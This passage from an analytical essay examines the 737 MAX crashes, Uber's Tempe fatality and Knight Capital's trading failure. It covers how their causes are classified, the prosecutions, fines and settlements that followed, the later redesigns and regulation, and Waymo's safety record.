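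| Installation error | A miscalibrated vane, on the Lion Air aircraft only | None reported | One of eight servers lacked the update |
| Missing safeguard | No comparison of the two vanes | Volvo's braking was off and there was no second operator | No automatic stop and no check on the router's output |

These kinds of fault overlap, since a missing safeguard is usually also a missing requirement, but each calls for a different check. Testing the code against its requirements can reveal a code fault, and inspecting the servers would have revealed Knight's installation error. Neither check would have revealed the error in MCAS's requirements, because testing software against a bad requirement only confirms that the software meets it. To find a requirements error, somebody has to start from the harm, such as a dive that the pilots cannot stop, and ask what could cause it.

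Of the three disasters, only Knight's centered on a clear code fault. Leveson's account is the better description of the other two, although the MAX crashes also began with a vane that failed in the ordinary sense.

Safeguards are the most general remedy because they can work against all of these faults, but they must not depend on the same mistaken assumption as the software. A second computer running MCAS from the same vane would have given the same wrong command, but a second vane would probably have shown that something was wrong.

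Even separately written programs can share mistakes. Daniels and Tudor describe a 1986 experiment by Leveson and John Knight in which people independently wrote programs to the same requirements. Each program was very reliable, but several failed on the same test much more often than the researchers expected. The experiment could not measure the effect of bad requirements, since everyone worked from the same set.

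### Which reading is more useful

Perrow's broad reading counts designs and procedures as components, so almost every software disaster involves a failed component. In the one at the English reactor, the failed component was the instruction to leave the controls alone. A narrower reading counts a part as failed only if it departs from its specification, which makes almost every software disaster an interaction accident. The narrower reading also requires a specification to compare the software with, and AI models do not have a complete written one.

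We can't tell from either reading whether an accident was inevitable. Perrow's system accidents also contain failed components, so calling MCAS a failed component is not enough to classify the MAX crashes as component failure accidents. That classification depends mainly on how much Boeing's engineers had foreseen.

Leveson's reading is more useful for prevention. Engineers who attribute accidents to broken parts tend to respond with more reliable parts or duplicates, neither of which corrects a bad requirement. Those who expect accidents to come from interactions between working parts have a reason to study the whole system before anything breaks. This approach is meant to find gaps like the omission of the alarms from Boeing's simulator tests. Knight is a partial exception because it involved a broken counter and a missed server.

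The broad reading is better for deciding who should fix the problem afterward. Saying "the parts interacted badly" can sound as if nobody was responsible, but people write requirements and can rewrite them.

Daniels and Tudor want engineers to write requirements in precise formal languages and check software against them by mathematical proof. In a trial they describe, a tool from Tudor's company found all 48 errors the organizers had planted in automotive requirements and designs, and one they had not. The other methods, including human review, also found all 48 but took longer. The trial is good evidence that the tool saves time, but not that it can detect a dangerous requirement. The requirement that MCAS act on one vane could have been clear and consistent. A proof would have exposed the danger only if Boeing had also written a requirement that no single vane fault may cause a dive the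 pilots cannot stop.

### Authors who reject the choice

Leveson does not think investigators should have to choose between failed parts and failed interactions. In her model, accidents happen when a system, including its managers and regulators, does not adequately control component failures, outside disturbances or unsafe interactions. She also argues that what people call the cause often depends on who chooses it.

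Leveson's example is an American Airlines flight that crashed near Cali, Colombia, in 1995. The pilot asked for clearance to make an approach using a beacon called Rozo, then typed "R" into the navigation computer. The computer's "R" was a different beacon, near Bogotá, and the aircraft turned towards mountains. Leveson lists seven explanations for the mistake, including that the crew did not check the entry, that the printed chart used "R" for Rozo, and that no international standard governed navigation databases. Each fits the facts, and preventing a repeat may require addressing all of them.

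Appicharla (2023) makes a related criticism of Daniels and Tudor in *The Boeing 737 MAX 8 Crashes*. Appicharla uses the psychologist James Reason's distinction between active failures by people such as pilots and latent failures, which are poor decisions higher up in an organization that may do no harm for years. On this view, advice to write better requirements doesn't address the organizational reasons for the bad ones. Appicharla also warns that hindsight can bias accident analysts, and that similar biases affect estimates of risk.

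The first objection applies mainly to an earlier paper by Daniels, as Appicharla acknowledges, because the 2022 paper is mostly about reliability statistics. It is still a strong objection to treating the MAX as a problem of requirements alone. Boeing's engineers had already asked about the single sensor, so the company needed a way to make sure that somebody with authority over the design followed up the question, rather than a formal language for noticing the problem.

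## Prosecutions, fines and damages

A dangerous decision can cause a preventable disaster without breaking any law. Where a law does apply, a court has to tie the breach to a particular person or company. Prosecutors charged Boeing with deceiving a regulator and Uber's operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, but they charged nobody at Knight. Vasquez is the only person convicted over the three disasters.

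### The charge against Boeing

In January 2021, federal prosecutors charged Boeing with one count of conspiracy to defraud the United States, according to the chronology in the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States v. The Boeing Company*. The charge concerned what Boeing told the FAA's Aircraft Evaluation Group, which decides how much training pilots need for a new model. Prosecutors did not accuse Boeing of causing 346 deaths or of building an unsafe aircraft. According to the facts Boeing admitted in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Non-Prosecution Agreement* (2025), it told the part of the FAA that decides whether the aircraft is fit to fly about the low-speed version of MCAS, but did not tell the Aircraft Evaluation Group.

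In August 2016, the training group provisionally chose Level B, the cheap computer course, believing that MCAS worked only in steep turns at high speed. That November, a Boeing technical pilot in a simulator saw what he took to be MCAS acting at low speed. He messaged a colleague that he had "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)". The colleague answered that it wasn't a lie, because no one had told them. Boeing admitted that both men understood from then on that the training group had outdated information, and that they deliberately did not correct it. The motive was money. Two years earlier, the technical pilot had written that if Boeing lost Level B, people would blame him for costing the company "tens of millions of dollars".

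The charge was for deceiving a federal agency, which is a federal crime, and prosecutors had messages that seemed to prove the deception. It did not cover the single vane, the "major" hazard rating or the missing simulator test, because engineering misjudgments are rarely federal crimes.

The choice of charge also affected how the courts explained the crashes. In October 2022, Judge Reed O'Connor ruled that the dead were legally crime victims because the conspiracy had directly harmed them. In The Volokh Conspiracy's *A Fifth Circuit Bait-and-Switch to Ignore Crime Victims' Rights*, the families' lawyer, Paul Cassell, gives the reasoning that honest disclosure would have led to training that would have prevented both crashes. *In re Naoise Connolly Ryan* (2026), from the Fifth Circuit federal appeals court, goes further and attributes the crashes simply to pilots' unfamiliarity with the changes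 to MCAS. That puts too much weight on training, since the Ethiopian crew had received Boeing's bulletin and still lost the aircraft.

### The 2021 agreement and the pilot's trial

Boeing and the prosecutors signed a deferred prosecution agreement on the day of the charge. Under the agreement, prosecutors would drop the charge if Boeing kept its promises for three years. Boeing had a strong reason to sign, because a criminal conviction would have cut it off from future government contracts, according to Michigan Public (2021).

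| | 2021 agreement | 2025 agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal penalty | $243.6 million | A further $243.6 million |
| Victims' families | $500 million | $444.5 million |
| Airlines | $1.77 billion | Nothing |
| Compliance and safety programs | No fixed sum | At least $455 million |
| Outside supervision | No independent monitor | A consultant of Boeing's choice |
| Total | About $2.5 billion | About $1.1 billion |

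About 70% of the 2021 settlement went to airlines for revenue they lost while the MAX was grounded, and less than a tenth was a penalty. Prosecutors decided against an independent monitor because the concealment seemed to be the work of particular individuals, according to the legal publisher PubKGroup. *Why Boeing Pilot Forkner was Acquitted in the 737 Max Prosecution*, a Seattle Times article republished by AviationPros, points out that the agreement also explicitly cleared Boeing's senior managers. In effect, the prosecutors treated the concealment as a component failure by two mid-level employees.

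Prosecutors charged only one Boeing employee over the MAX: Mark Forkner, the chief technical pilot who had asked the FAA to leave MCAS out of the manual. He faced four counts of wire fraud at his trial in March 2022. The case depended on whether he knew about the version of MCAS that operated at low speed. David Loffing, a senior engineer, testified that Forkner had phoned him after the simulator session and that Loffing had confirmed the change. The defense answered that no email, text or memo recorded such a call, and that Boeing's engineers had kept sending Forkner's group a document that described the old version. Barry St. Germain, a Boeing test pilot, testified that the simulator had malfunctioned and that the real MCAS could not have activated in those conditions.

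The jury acquitted Forkner in under two hours. According to the aviation magazine FLYING, one juror suggested that the problem was more a "corporate and regulatory failure of communication".

Boeing has admitted to a conspiracy that it carried out through two employees. A jury acquitted one of them, Forkner, and the government never charged the other. The admission and the acquittal are legally compatible, because an acquittal means only that prosecutors did not prove their case beyond reasonable doubt, and Boeing's admission did not bind Forkner. But the admission is weak evidence of what he knew. When the messages first became public, Boeing said they described a simulator glitch. It later accepted the prosecutors' version in an agreement that spared it a conviction and cleared its senior managers.

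### From a guilty plea to no prosecution

On 5 January 2024, two days before the agreement's three-year term ended, a panel covering an unused exit blew off an Alaska Airlines 737 MAX in flight. In May, the U.S. Department of Justice found that Boeing had broken the agreement by failing to run a proper anti-fraud program.

The details concern Boeing's factories more than MCAS. In assessments from 2021 to 2023, Boeing had identified a risk of delivering an unairworthy aircraft if workers did assembly steps out of order. Senior executives still prioritized moving aircraft through the factories, which is production pressure in Perrow's sense. Boeing also received hundreds of internal reports that workers were not following the rules for signing off their work, and it relies on those signatures when it certifies to the FAA that each aircraft is airworthy.

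The Justice Department credited Boeing with considerable improvements, including new rules on how it communicates with regulators. Still, the department's 2024 findings are hard to reconcile with its 2021 view that the company didn't need an independent monitor, because two dishonest employees would not explain a weakness in the records of whole factories.

Boeing agreed in July 2024 to plead guilty. JURIST's *Boeing will plead guilty to fraud conspiracy in US criminal case* (2024) lists the terms: a fine of $243.6 million, at least $455 million for compliance and safety, and an independent monitor. Many of the victims' families thought the deal too lenient. Judge O'Connor rejected it that December. He objected, among other things, to a clause about diversity in selecting the monitor and to the court having no say in the selection.

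In May 2025, the U.S. Department of Justice signed a non-prosecution agreement, a weaker outcome for the families. It required no guilty plea and, as Fortune (2025) reports, let Boeing pick its own compliance consultant. Only $243.6 million of the $1.1 billion was a new penalty, although the Fifth Circuit describes the whole amount as fines. Boeing could count compliance spending from as far back as July 2024. The families' fund comes to nearly $1.3 million for each person killed. The department also required at least 80% of Boeing's directors to attend a meeting with the families in person, and barred the company from publicly contradicting the facts it had admitted.

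The two criminal penalties totaled $487.2 million, which the department called the legal maximum. Prosecutors calculated the maximum as twice Boeing's gain, meaning what it saved by avoiding simulator training. The families based their figure on the harm the crime did. Versprille (2024), in *Boeing 737 Max crash victims’ families ask the Justice Department to fine*, reports that they wanted a fine of $25 billion, about fifty times the combined penalties.

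O'Connor reluctantly dismissed the charge on 6 November 2025. He wrote that the agreement did not provide "the necessary accountability" to keep passengers safe, Fortune reports. The department had argued that a jury might acquit Boeing and leave it with no further punishment. O'Connor called this worry "unserious" because Boeing's chief executive and chief legal officer had signed a confession, according to The Texas Lawbook. Forkner's acquittal gives the department's argument some support, but he had not signed a confession. O'Connor still concluded that a judge may not refuse a dismissal merely because he thinks it is bad for the public, if prosecutors have acted in good faith and given real reasons.

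The families did not all agree about the deal. Boeing's lawyer told the appeals court that more than 60 of them had "affirmatively supported" it and that dozens more had not opposed it, according to the San Mateo Daily Journal's *Families of plane crash victims ask US appeals court*.

Those who did object lost again on 31 March 2026. The Fifth Circuit held that their challenge to the 2021 agreement was moot because Boeing's breach had already ended the agreement. It also held that it had no power to review whether the dismissal served the public interest. Cassell protests in The Volokh Conspiracy that the same court had rejected the challenge as premature in 2023. The families lost both times even though O'Connor had found that the department broke the law by not consulting them before the first deal. They asked the full court to reconsider, arguing that the ruling lets companies exploit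 a "mootness" loophole (Chiem, 2026, *737 Max Families Ask Full 5th Circ. To Weigh DOJ-Boeing Deal*). The court refused in May (Curley, 2026, *5th Circ. Won't Rehear DOJ's Dropped Boeing Criminal Case*).

The criminal case against Boeing has ended without a conviction, but prosecutors can revive the charge if the company breaks the 2025 agreement. The agreement lasts two years, and prosecutors may extend it by up to a year or end it early.

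### What Boeing told investors and juries

In September 2022, Boeing also agreed to pay $200 million, and its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, $1 million, to settle charges of misleading investors (SEC, 2022). The SEC found that both had been negligent, a lesser fault than intent to deceive. They neither admitted nor denied the findings. A month after the Lion Air crash, Boeing had issued a press release, which Muilenburg edited and approved, that picked out the parts of an Indonesian report suggesting pilot error and poor maintenance. It did not mention that an internal review had already judged MCAS an "airplane safety issue" or that Boeing had begun to redesign it.

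This is the only penalty any senior Boeing executive has paid to a regulator over the MAX, and it was for what Muilenburg said about the aircraft after people had died in it.

Boeing settled the vast majority of the families' civil claims on undisclosed terms. In 2021, it accepted liability for the Ethiopian crash in an agreement with most of the families suing it, who gave up punitive damages in return. A few cases reached a jury. The first verdict, in November 2025, awarded more than $28 million to the family of Shikha Garg, a United Nations consultant. A Chicago jury awarded $49.5 million in May 2026 to the family of Samya Stumo, who was 24, and another awarded $29 million that August to the family of Michael Ryan, an engineer with the UN World Food Programme, according to CP24's *U.S. jury awards US$29M damages to Boeing 737 Max victim’s family* (2026). Ryan's case was among the last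 still pending.

Ryan's widow, Naoise Connolly Ryan, had also led the challenge in the Fifth Circuit. Her lawyer said she wanted accountability from a jury rather than money directly from Boeing. At the trial, she heard Boeing admit "100% responsibility" for the crash in open court for the first time, according to *Widow of UN worker killed in 2019 Boeing 737 Max crash* (Finn, 2026).

That admission was much broader than the criminal one because it covered the crash itself, not just what two employees had told the FAA. But it did not establish what caused the crash. Boeing can owe the families full compensation even if the French investigators were right that the crew's handling contributed. Once a company accepts responsibility, the jury mainly decides what the loss was worth, and has little reason to ask who approved the single vane or why nobody followed up the engineers' questions about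 it.

### Uber and its operator

Maricopa County, which includes Tempe, had once worked with Uber on a public safety campaign, so it passed the case to a prosecutor in neighboring Yavapai County. In March 2019, the Yavapai prosecutor, Sheila Polk, wrote that there was "no basis for criminal liability for the Uber corporation". The law firm Jones Day (2019) notes that her office gave no further explanation.

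Polk's reasons are a matter of guesswork. Arizona had not required Uber to submit a safety plan or keep a second operator in the car, so the company could not have broken a rule on either point. She also wrote eight months before the NTSB published its findings on Uber's safety management.

Polk treated the operator differently. She said the video of the crash probably did not show events accurately, and she asked for an expert analysis of what a person in the driver's seat would or should have seen, according to Smart Cities Dive. That is a sensible question to ask about a driver, and a comparable one about Uber would have been what a careful company would have done before sending the car out with one person in it.

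A Maricopa County grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020, after the NTSB had named her inattention as the probable cause of the crash. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation without prison time. Uber had settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash and closed its Arizona test program (Fortune, 2019). The terms of the settlement are private.

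### Knight's penalty

Knight was the only respondent in the SEC's case. The SEC fined the firm $12 million, the first penalty under the 2010 market access rule, which required brokers to control the orders they sent to the market. It also censured Knight and made it hire an independent consultant to review its controls. The SEC refers to the person who missed the eighth server only as "one of Knight's technicians". It brought no case against the chief executive, although it found his annual certification of the firm's controls defective.

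The penalty was under 3% of Knight's loss, or about what the router had lost every 70 seconds. Knight probably learned little from the penalty that it had not already learned from the loss. Its value was in showing other brokers that the SEC would enforce the rule, and that they could break it simply by lacking the right controls.

### Who took the blame

| | Person nearest the machine | Other employees | Company | Senior executives |
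|---|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | The pilots died; Boeing at first pointed to pilot error | Forkner, tried and acquitted | $487.2 million in criminal penalties and $200 million to the SEC, but no conviction | Muilenburg paid $1 million |
| Uber | Vasquez, convicted of endangerment | No charges | No charges; private settlement with the family | No charges |
| Knight | Technician, not named or charged | No charges | $12 million | No charges |

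Perrow expected investigators to blame operators first. Boeing's 2018 press release fits this pattern, since it drew attention to the pilots and mechanics when the company already knew it had to change the software. But within a few years Boeing had accepted legal responsibility for the Ethiopian crash, and no court has held the pilots of that flight at fault. Perrow's claim describes the first months after a disaster better than it predicts the outcome.

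Madeleine Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone" to describe how the nearest human absorbs the blame for an automated system. Elish argues that this protects the reputation of the technology and its makers. It happens because people still assign responsibility as if the operator were in charge, even after a machine has taken over most of the control.

The legal outcome of the Tempe crash fits the idea closely. Uber designed the software, switched off Volvo's braking and removed the second operator, but Vasquez, the remaining operator, was the only person convicted. The fit is imperfect because Vasquez was not doing her job. Even so, her conviction ended the criminal case without any court examining why Uber had relied on her so heavily.

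Forkner's case resembles a moral crumple zone, although he neither operated the aircraft nor designed MCAS. Richard Reed, a former FAA safety engineer, called him a scapegoat and "a small tooth on a small cog" in the Boeing machine, but added that he was "certainly not innocent". Forkner was the person nearest to the regulator, and his messages were crude, memorable and easy to show to a jury. Blaming him would have protected Boeing's managers more than its technology, but the jury acquitted him and Boeing paid.

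The technician at Knight was the person closest to the error but received no public blame. The best explanation is the law that applied. The market access rule required the firm to have certain controls, so the SEC could prove a violation without finding a culprit. Arizona had placed no comparable duty on Uber, while ordinary criminal law already covered a person in a driver's seat who was not looking. Boeing's case fell in between. The clearest duty prosecutors could enforce was not to deceive the FAA, and to prove deceit they needed particular people who had known the truth. If this explanation is right, whether the person nearest the error is blamed depends a good deal on whether anyone had written down the company's duties before the accident.

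### Does punishment make systems safer?

The families who opposed the Boeing deals made two arguments for punishment. Paul Njoroge, who lost his wife and three children on the Ethiopian flight, said that ending a criminal case behind closed doors "erodes trust and weakens deterrence", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Judge O'Connor Grants the Government's Motion to Dismiss the Conspiracy Charge* (2025). He also asked for a public hearing of what the company had done, which has value even if it deters nobody.

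Arithmetic supports him on deterrence. Suppose a company gains G by hiding something, expects to be caught with probability p, and would then pay a fine F. On average, it profits from hiding it if p × F is less than G. The 2021 penalty equaled Boeing's estimated gain, so a company would have expected to profit unless it was certain of being caught, in which case it would have broken even. Doubling the penalty in 2025 lowered the break-even probability to one half. This calculation leaves out Boeing's other costs, such as the $1.77 billion for airlines, which far exceeded the gain. But those costs came from the crashes, and employees who do not expect a crash will not count them.

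Many safety researchers, including Sidney Dekker, think that punishing people for honest mistakes does more harm than good. The people who know most about a hazard are often those who caused it or nearly did, and they will keep quiet if speaking puts them at risk. Aviation has acted on this for decades. The FAA normally waives the penalty for a pilot who promptly reports an unintentional violation to a confidential program run by NASA, as long as there was no crime or accident. In 2001, Denmark began protecting air traffic controllers who reported their own errors, and reports rose from about 15 in one year to more than 900 in the next. The increase suggests that controllers had been leaving many errors unreported, though it doesn't show that accidents became less frequent.

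Parts of the Boeing case support this. Forkner's prosecution relied heavily on his private messages, and a cautious employee could conclude that it is safer not to write such things down. The emails in which Boeing's engineers asked about the single vane are just as useful to a prosecutor, yet the company needed more such questions. An FAA test pilot prepared a presentation arguing that the indictment was "detracting from the real lessons". In April 2024, Boeing disclosed to prosecutors that workers at its South Carolina plant had marked steps as complete when they were not. A month later the department found the company in breach, partly because of those false records. The department objected to Boeing's weak controls, and hiding the records would have been far worse for the company, but a breach finding so soon after the disclosure cannot have encouraged further ones.

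Trials also revealed less than Njoroge had hoped. Forkner's trial lasted under four days and, according to AviationPros, did not cover management's orders to minimize training or how Boeing's engineers had missed the flaws in MCAS. A guilty plea would have avoided a trial. Most of what the public knows about MCAS's design comes from investigators and a congressional committee, none of whom could punish anyone.

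The reporting argument has less force against the charge prosecutors brought, because they accused Boeing of concealing a change rather than making a bad one. An engineer who misjudges a hazard and tells the FAA has nothing to fear from such a law, and one who is tempted to keep quiet has a reason to speak. The 2025 agreement likewise requires Boeing to promptly report any evidence that its employees have defrauded a regulator or an airline. But concealment is hard to prove because a person who hides a fact can look much like one who never learned it, as Forkner's jury found.

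Each company had warnings before its disaster, but nobody was required to act on them. Boeing's engineers had raised the single vane and the repeated trimming in writing, Uber had caught 18 operators using their phones, and Knight's staff had received 97 emails before the market opened. Protecting the people who spoke up would therefore have changed little. Penalizing a company for lacking a required safeguard addresses this problem more directly than charging an individual, and it gives technicians no reason to hide mistakes. But shareholders pay the penalty, while the managers who left the safeguard out may lose nothing.

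## What was redesigned afterwards

After an accident, engineers and regulators can repair the faulty part, add a backup, or loosen the coupling so that a failure spreads more slowly and people have time to act. In Perrow's theory, a repair prevents only a repeat of the same failure. He distrusted backups because each one adds a part that can interact with the rest, as the extra piece of zirconium did at the Fermi reactor. He favored simpler and more loosely coupled designs, which limit the harm from failures nobody has predicted.

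The table sorts the main changes, although some could go in more than one column.

| | Repaired part | Added backup | Looser coupling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 737 MAX | MCAS acts once per event | Second vane, computers that check each other, and later a calculated third reading | Pilots can control the aircraft with the column alone after MCAS acts |
| Uber's test cars | Software remembers where an object has been | Volvo's braking, a second operator and an attention camera | Lower speed and no delay before braking |
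| Stock trading | Exchanges must test their systems | Exchanges must keep backup systems | Capital limits and switches that cut a firm off |

### The new MCAS

The FAA let the MAX fly again in November 2020, 20 months after grounding it, under conditions set out in its *Airworthiness Directives; The Boeing Company Airplanes* (2020). MCAS now needs readings from both vanes. If they differ by more than 5.5 degrees for a set time, the computers switch MCAS off for the rest of the flight and turn on a warning light. The vanes differed by about 21 degrees on the Lion Air flight and 59 on the Ethiopian one, so the new software would almost certainly have disabled MCAS on both.

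Once MCAS has responded to an angle of attack that is too high, it can't act again until the angle has fallen. It stops trimming before the pilots would need more than the column to control the nose.

The limit on trimming loosens the coupling between a false reading and a dive. In its review of the aircraft, the FAA (2020) required that safe flight after any foreseeable stabilizer failure not depend on how quickly the crew carry out an emergency procedure. Boeing's original hazard rating had depended on the crew's speed in carrying out such a procedure.

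The review also found a danger that had played no part in the crashes. A very rare fault in a flight control computer, perhaps in a single chip, could move the stabilizer the wrong way and leave the pilots little time to respond. Boeing made the two flight control computers check each other's trim commands and block incorrect ones. Retracing the two accidents would not have revealed this danger, which the FAA found by examining the whole trim system, as Leveson recommends.

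Every US airline pilot had to complete special training before flying the MAX, including time in a full flight simulator, which Boeing had worked hard to avoid. Boeing added or revised eight emergency procedures. The vane's manufacturer added an independent final check to its repair instructions, and airlines had to test both vanes on every aircraft. This time the FAA handled all the approvals of the MCAS changes itself and spent more than 60,000 hours on the work.

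The FAA also had Boeing test the force needed to turn the manual trim wheel, using a mock-up to measure how hard pilots could push. The wheel met the rules up to the aircraft's maximum operating speed, but the Ethiopian aircraft flew above that speed for much of its last few minutes. The limit on how far MCAS can move the stabilizer is therefore probably the better protection.

### Two sensors or three

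Many people who commented on the FAA's proposal, including the British Airline Pilots Association and families of those killed on Ethiopian 302, wanted at least three angle-of-attack readings. With two vanes, the computers can detect a disagreement but not which reading is wrong. In INFORMS's *The Boeing 737 MAX Crisis* (2019), Arnold Barnett, a statistician who studies aviation risk, pointed out that if the faulty vane were the one reading normal, MCAS would stay off when the aircraft really was close to a stall. He preferred Airbus's usual policy of fitting three sensors and going with the majority.

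The FAA replied that the aircraft can fly safely without MCAS. If MCAS is off near a stall, the column feels lighter than the rules normally allow, but the pilot can still push it forward and lower the nose. The computers therefore only have to detect that the vanes disagree and stop MCAS, without identifying which vane is bad.

This is a good answer, and majority voting has its own weakness, because two wrong vanes that agree can outvote a correct one. The FAA also considered cases in which the comparison would fail. Birds might damage both vanes at once in the same way, or the computers might detect an electrical fault in one vane and let MCAS continue on the other alone, which could then fail undetected. In either case MCAS would act wrongly, but only once, and the FAA's tests showed that pilots could control the result.

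However, the reply applies only to MCAS. One faulty angle-of-attack vane can still set off conflicting alarms, and pilots then need to know which side's readings to trust.

### The certification law

Congress passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can change an aircraft's flight path without a command from the crew, as MCAS could. Before the FAA delegates work to a manufacturer, it must check the assumptions about human behavior that the work relies on. The act also gave Boeing two years to finish certifying its remaining MAX models. After that, the FAA could not approve a new airliner without a modern crew-alerting system, which the 737 has never had.

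Boeing missed the deadline for two models, the MAX 7 and MAX 10, and Congress let it leave out the alerting system. In return, Boeing had to add another means of monitoring the angle of attack and a switch to silence a false stall warning (AIN, *Appropriations Deal Eases Boeing's Max Cert Burden*, 2022). According to Aviation Week's *New Federal Law Mandates Safety System Upgrades For 737 MAX*, Boeing must pay to fit both to every MAX within three years of the MAX 10's approval. The FAA approved the MAX 10 in October 2026 (Ryan, 2026, *FAA Certifies Boeing 737 MAX 10*), so the work should be complete by October 2029.

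An engineer quoted by AirInsight calls the third reading a "virtual third source", which the aircraft calculates without another vane and compares with its two physical sensors. Boeing's deputy chief pilot for the 737 expects it to shorten a long checklist considerably, according to the company's *Key 737 MAX upgrade to ease pilot workload* (2026). Boeing's managers had rejected a similar idea, synthetic airspeed, in 2013.

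A reasonable argument for the compromise is that pilots who move between 737 models would otherwise have to use two different alerting systems. But a modern alerting system could help a crew with many kinds of failure, while the replacement deals mainly with the one that caused two crashes.

### Uber's changes

Uber stopped testing on public roads after the Tempe crash and resumed in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh. According to the NTSB, Uber had by then changed its software to predict an object's path from all of its earlier positions, even if its classification changed, and to allow for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. Uber had also removed the one-second delay before emergency braking, and the car now braked hard even when that could only make a crash less severe.

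After the crash, Volvo's emergency braking stayed on while Uber's software drove. The companies had considered the two systems incompatible, but within nine months they resolved the conflict by changing the frequency of Uber's radars and setting rules for which system's braking command took priority. Uber also put a second operator back in the car. A camera monitored the person in the driver's seat, sounded a chime if that person looked away for several seconds, and sent a report to a supervisor. Any employee could now ask for testing to stop over a safety concern.

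Uber simulated the Tempe crash with its new software. The software classified Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original moment of impact and braked in time. This is encouraging but weak evidence, since Uber had redesigned the software with that crash in mind.

The new limits on speed and braking protect against a wider range of mistakes. Uber cut its top testing speed from 45 mph to 25 and let the car increase its braking four times as fast. These changes would have helped even if the software had been no better at recognizing people and had still detected the emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. Assuming the same maximum braking force and ignoring delays in the brakes, a car traveling at 43 mph would have hit Herzberg at about 24 mph instead of 39. A car traveling at 25 mph would have been about 13 meters away and could have stopped in 11.

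Perrow favored this kind of remedy and expected its drawback. A car confined to a mile of slow streets is much safer, but few companies could run a profitable business that way.

### The review that never became mandatory

In December 2019, the NTSB (2019) also asked the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, to require developers to submit a safety report before testing on public roads. NHTSA would then judge whether their safeguards were adequate, including how developers kept operators attentive.

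NHTSA declined three months later. In its letter, it argued that developers did not agree on how to evaluate such reports and that voluntary disclosure was the best and quickest approach (NHTSA, 2020). This disagreement was a real difficulty, but NHTSA could have checked for a second operator or working emergency braking without resolving it.

According to the NTSB's *Investigative Outcomes and Recommendations*, under the voluntary approach NHTSA does not evaluate the reports it receives, many of those reports lack meaningful safety information, and no federal rule requires developers to manage the risks of testing.

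Congress has considered a partial substitute, the SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in February 2026. Sidley's *Members of Congress Propose a New Bill to Regulate Autonomous Vehicles* explains that the bill would make manufacturers write a safety case, a structured argument that their system is safe, and make it available to regulators. According to Smart Cities Dive, Michael Brooks of the Center for Auto Safety objected that manufacturers would not have to submit safety cases routinely. The law firm Holland & Knight (2026) reported in June that the House committee responsible for car safety had passed other vehicle legislation without major provisions on self-driving cars.

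NHTSA has since begun work on rules for how self-driving cars should behave on the road. Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) reports that the agency wants objective tests of driving ability and hopes to finish the rules before President Trump's term ends. Such tests could show whether a finished car meets a standard, but they would not replace a review of how a company protects the public while it is still developing the car.

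### Trading limits and off switches

When Knight's failure happened, the SEC's 2010 market access rule already required the most useful remedy, an automatic capital limit that blocks excessive orders before they reach the market.

The other remedy is a "kill switch", which cancels a firm's outstanding orders and blocks new ones. US exchanges began offering these to brokers in the years after Knight's loss, and since 2018 the European Union has required firms that trade by algorithm to have one. Both measures loosen the coupling because they stop the damage before anyone has found the cause. The capital limit is more dependable because it works automatically. Knight's staff took 45 minutes to disconnect.

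These measures mainly protect the firm and could cause problems for the market. If many firms hit their limits or disconnected during the same fall in prices, buyers would disappear, much as they did in the Flash Crash.

In November 2014, the SEC adopted Regulation SCI (Systems Compliance and Integrity), which requires the organizations it covers to test their systems, keep backups and report serious failures. It covers stock exchanges, clearing agencies, the larger alternative trading systems and the firms that distribute combined market data. It does not cover ordinary brokers, so Knight's order router would have fallen outside it. The SEC proposed extending the regulation to the largest brokers in March 2023 but withdrew the proposal in June 2025.

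### The 737 MAX since its return

David and colleagues report that the redesigned MCAS has had no critical failures in millions of flight hours. That record is long enough to show that the repair worked. Barnett put the risk of death on a MAX flight before the grounding at about 1 in 300,000. Three million flight hours equal 1.2 million flights of two and a half hours each. At the old rate, about four of those flights would have ended in a fatal crash, and the chance of no fatal crash would have been about 2%.

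Showing that the MAX is as safe as other airliners would take much longer. Barnett gives the worldwide risk as 1 in 7.9 million, so the MAX would need about 24 million flights without a fatal crash to give 95% confidence that its risk was that low.

The most serious failure since the aircraft's return came from a manufacturing error, unrelated to MCAS or any other software. In January 2024, a door plug, the panel that fills an unused exit, blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 as it climbed from Portland, Oregon. The rush of air tore the shirt off a teenage boy, but the seats beside the hole happened to be empty and nobody died. The NTSB found that factory workers had opened the plug so that others could repair rivets, and that nobody had put back the four bolts that held it in place.

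This was a manufacturing error that required no unusual combination of faults. Downer, writing before the investigation ended, found it worrying for that reason. When a manufacturer is to blame for a modern airliner's failure, the cause is usually something its tests could easily have missed. Fastening bolts is among the easiest parts of building a reliable aircraft. Boeing had repaired MCAS, but the repair did not improve how it tracked work in its factories.

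### Waymo and what low accident rates can show

Alphabet's Waymo runs the largest paid robotaxi service in the United States, with no operator in the car. In November 2026, Fortune reported that Waymo's analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles through June found 82% fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers would have had. The figure is Waymo's own and depends on which drivers it counts as comparable, but the difference is large and injury crashes are common enough to measure over that distance.

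The same month, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a closed construction zone and one tried to get around police cars holding back traffic. Waymo said nobody was hurt, and it paused driverless freeway rides across the country. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Carscoops, 2026) reported two recalls by the end of November, one with no fix yet available.

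The low crash rate and these failures can both be real, because an average over all roads is weak evidence about unusual situations and even weaker evidence about very rare accidents. If some combination of faults caused a disaster once in a billion miles on average, there would be a 76% chance of seeing none in 270 million miles (e^(−0.27) ≈ 0.76).

Crash rates also treat each car as a separate risk, but Waymo's cars share software and can all make the same mistake at once. Smart Cities Dive notes that some of the cars stopped and blocked streets in San Francisco when a power cut darkened the traffic signals. A problem like that may injure nobody and never appear in the crash figures, but it could be serious if it blocked an ambulance.

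Perrow expected system accidents to be rare, so a good record can't refute his claim that they are inevitable. The failures since these redesigns don't support the claim either, because most of them had ordinary causes or had happened before. Claims Journal reported in July that Waymo had already recalled thousands of cars and suspended freeway driving once in 2026, after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. If a Waymo car now killed somebody in a freeway construction zone, it would be very hard to argue that nobody could have foreseen it.

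## AI agents in 2026 and the lessons of the earlier cases

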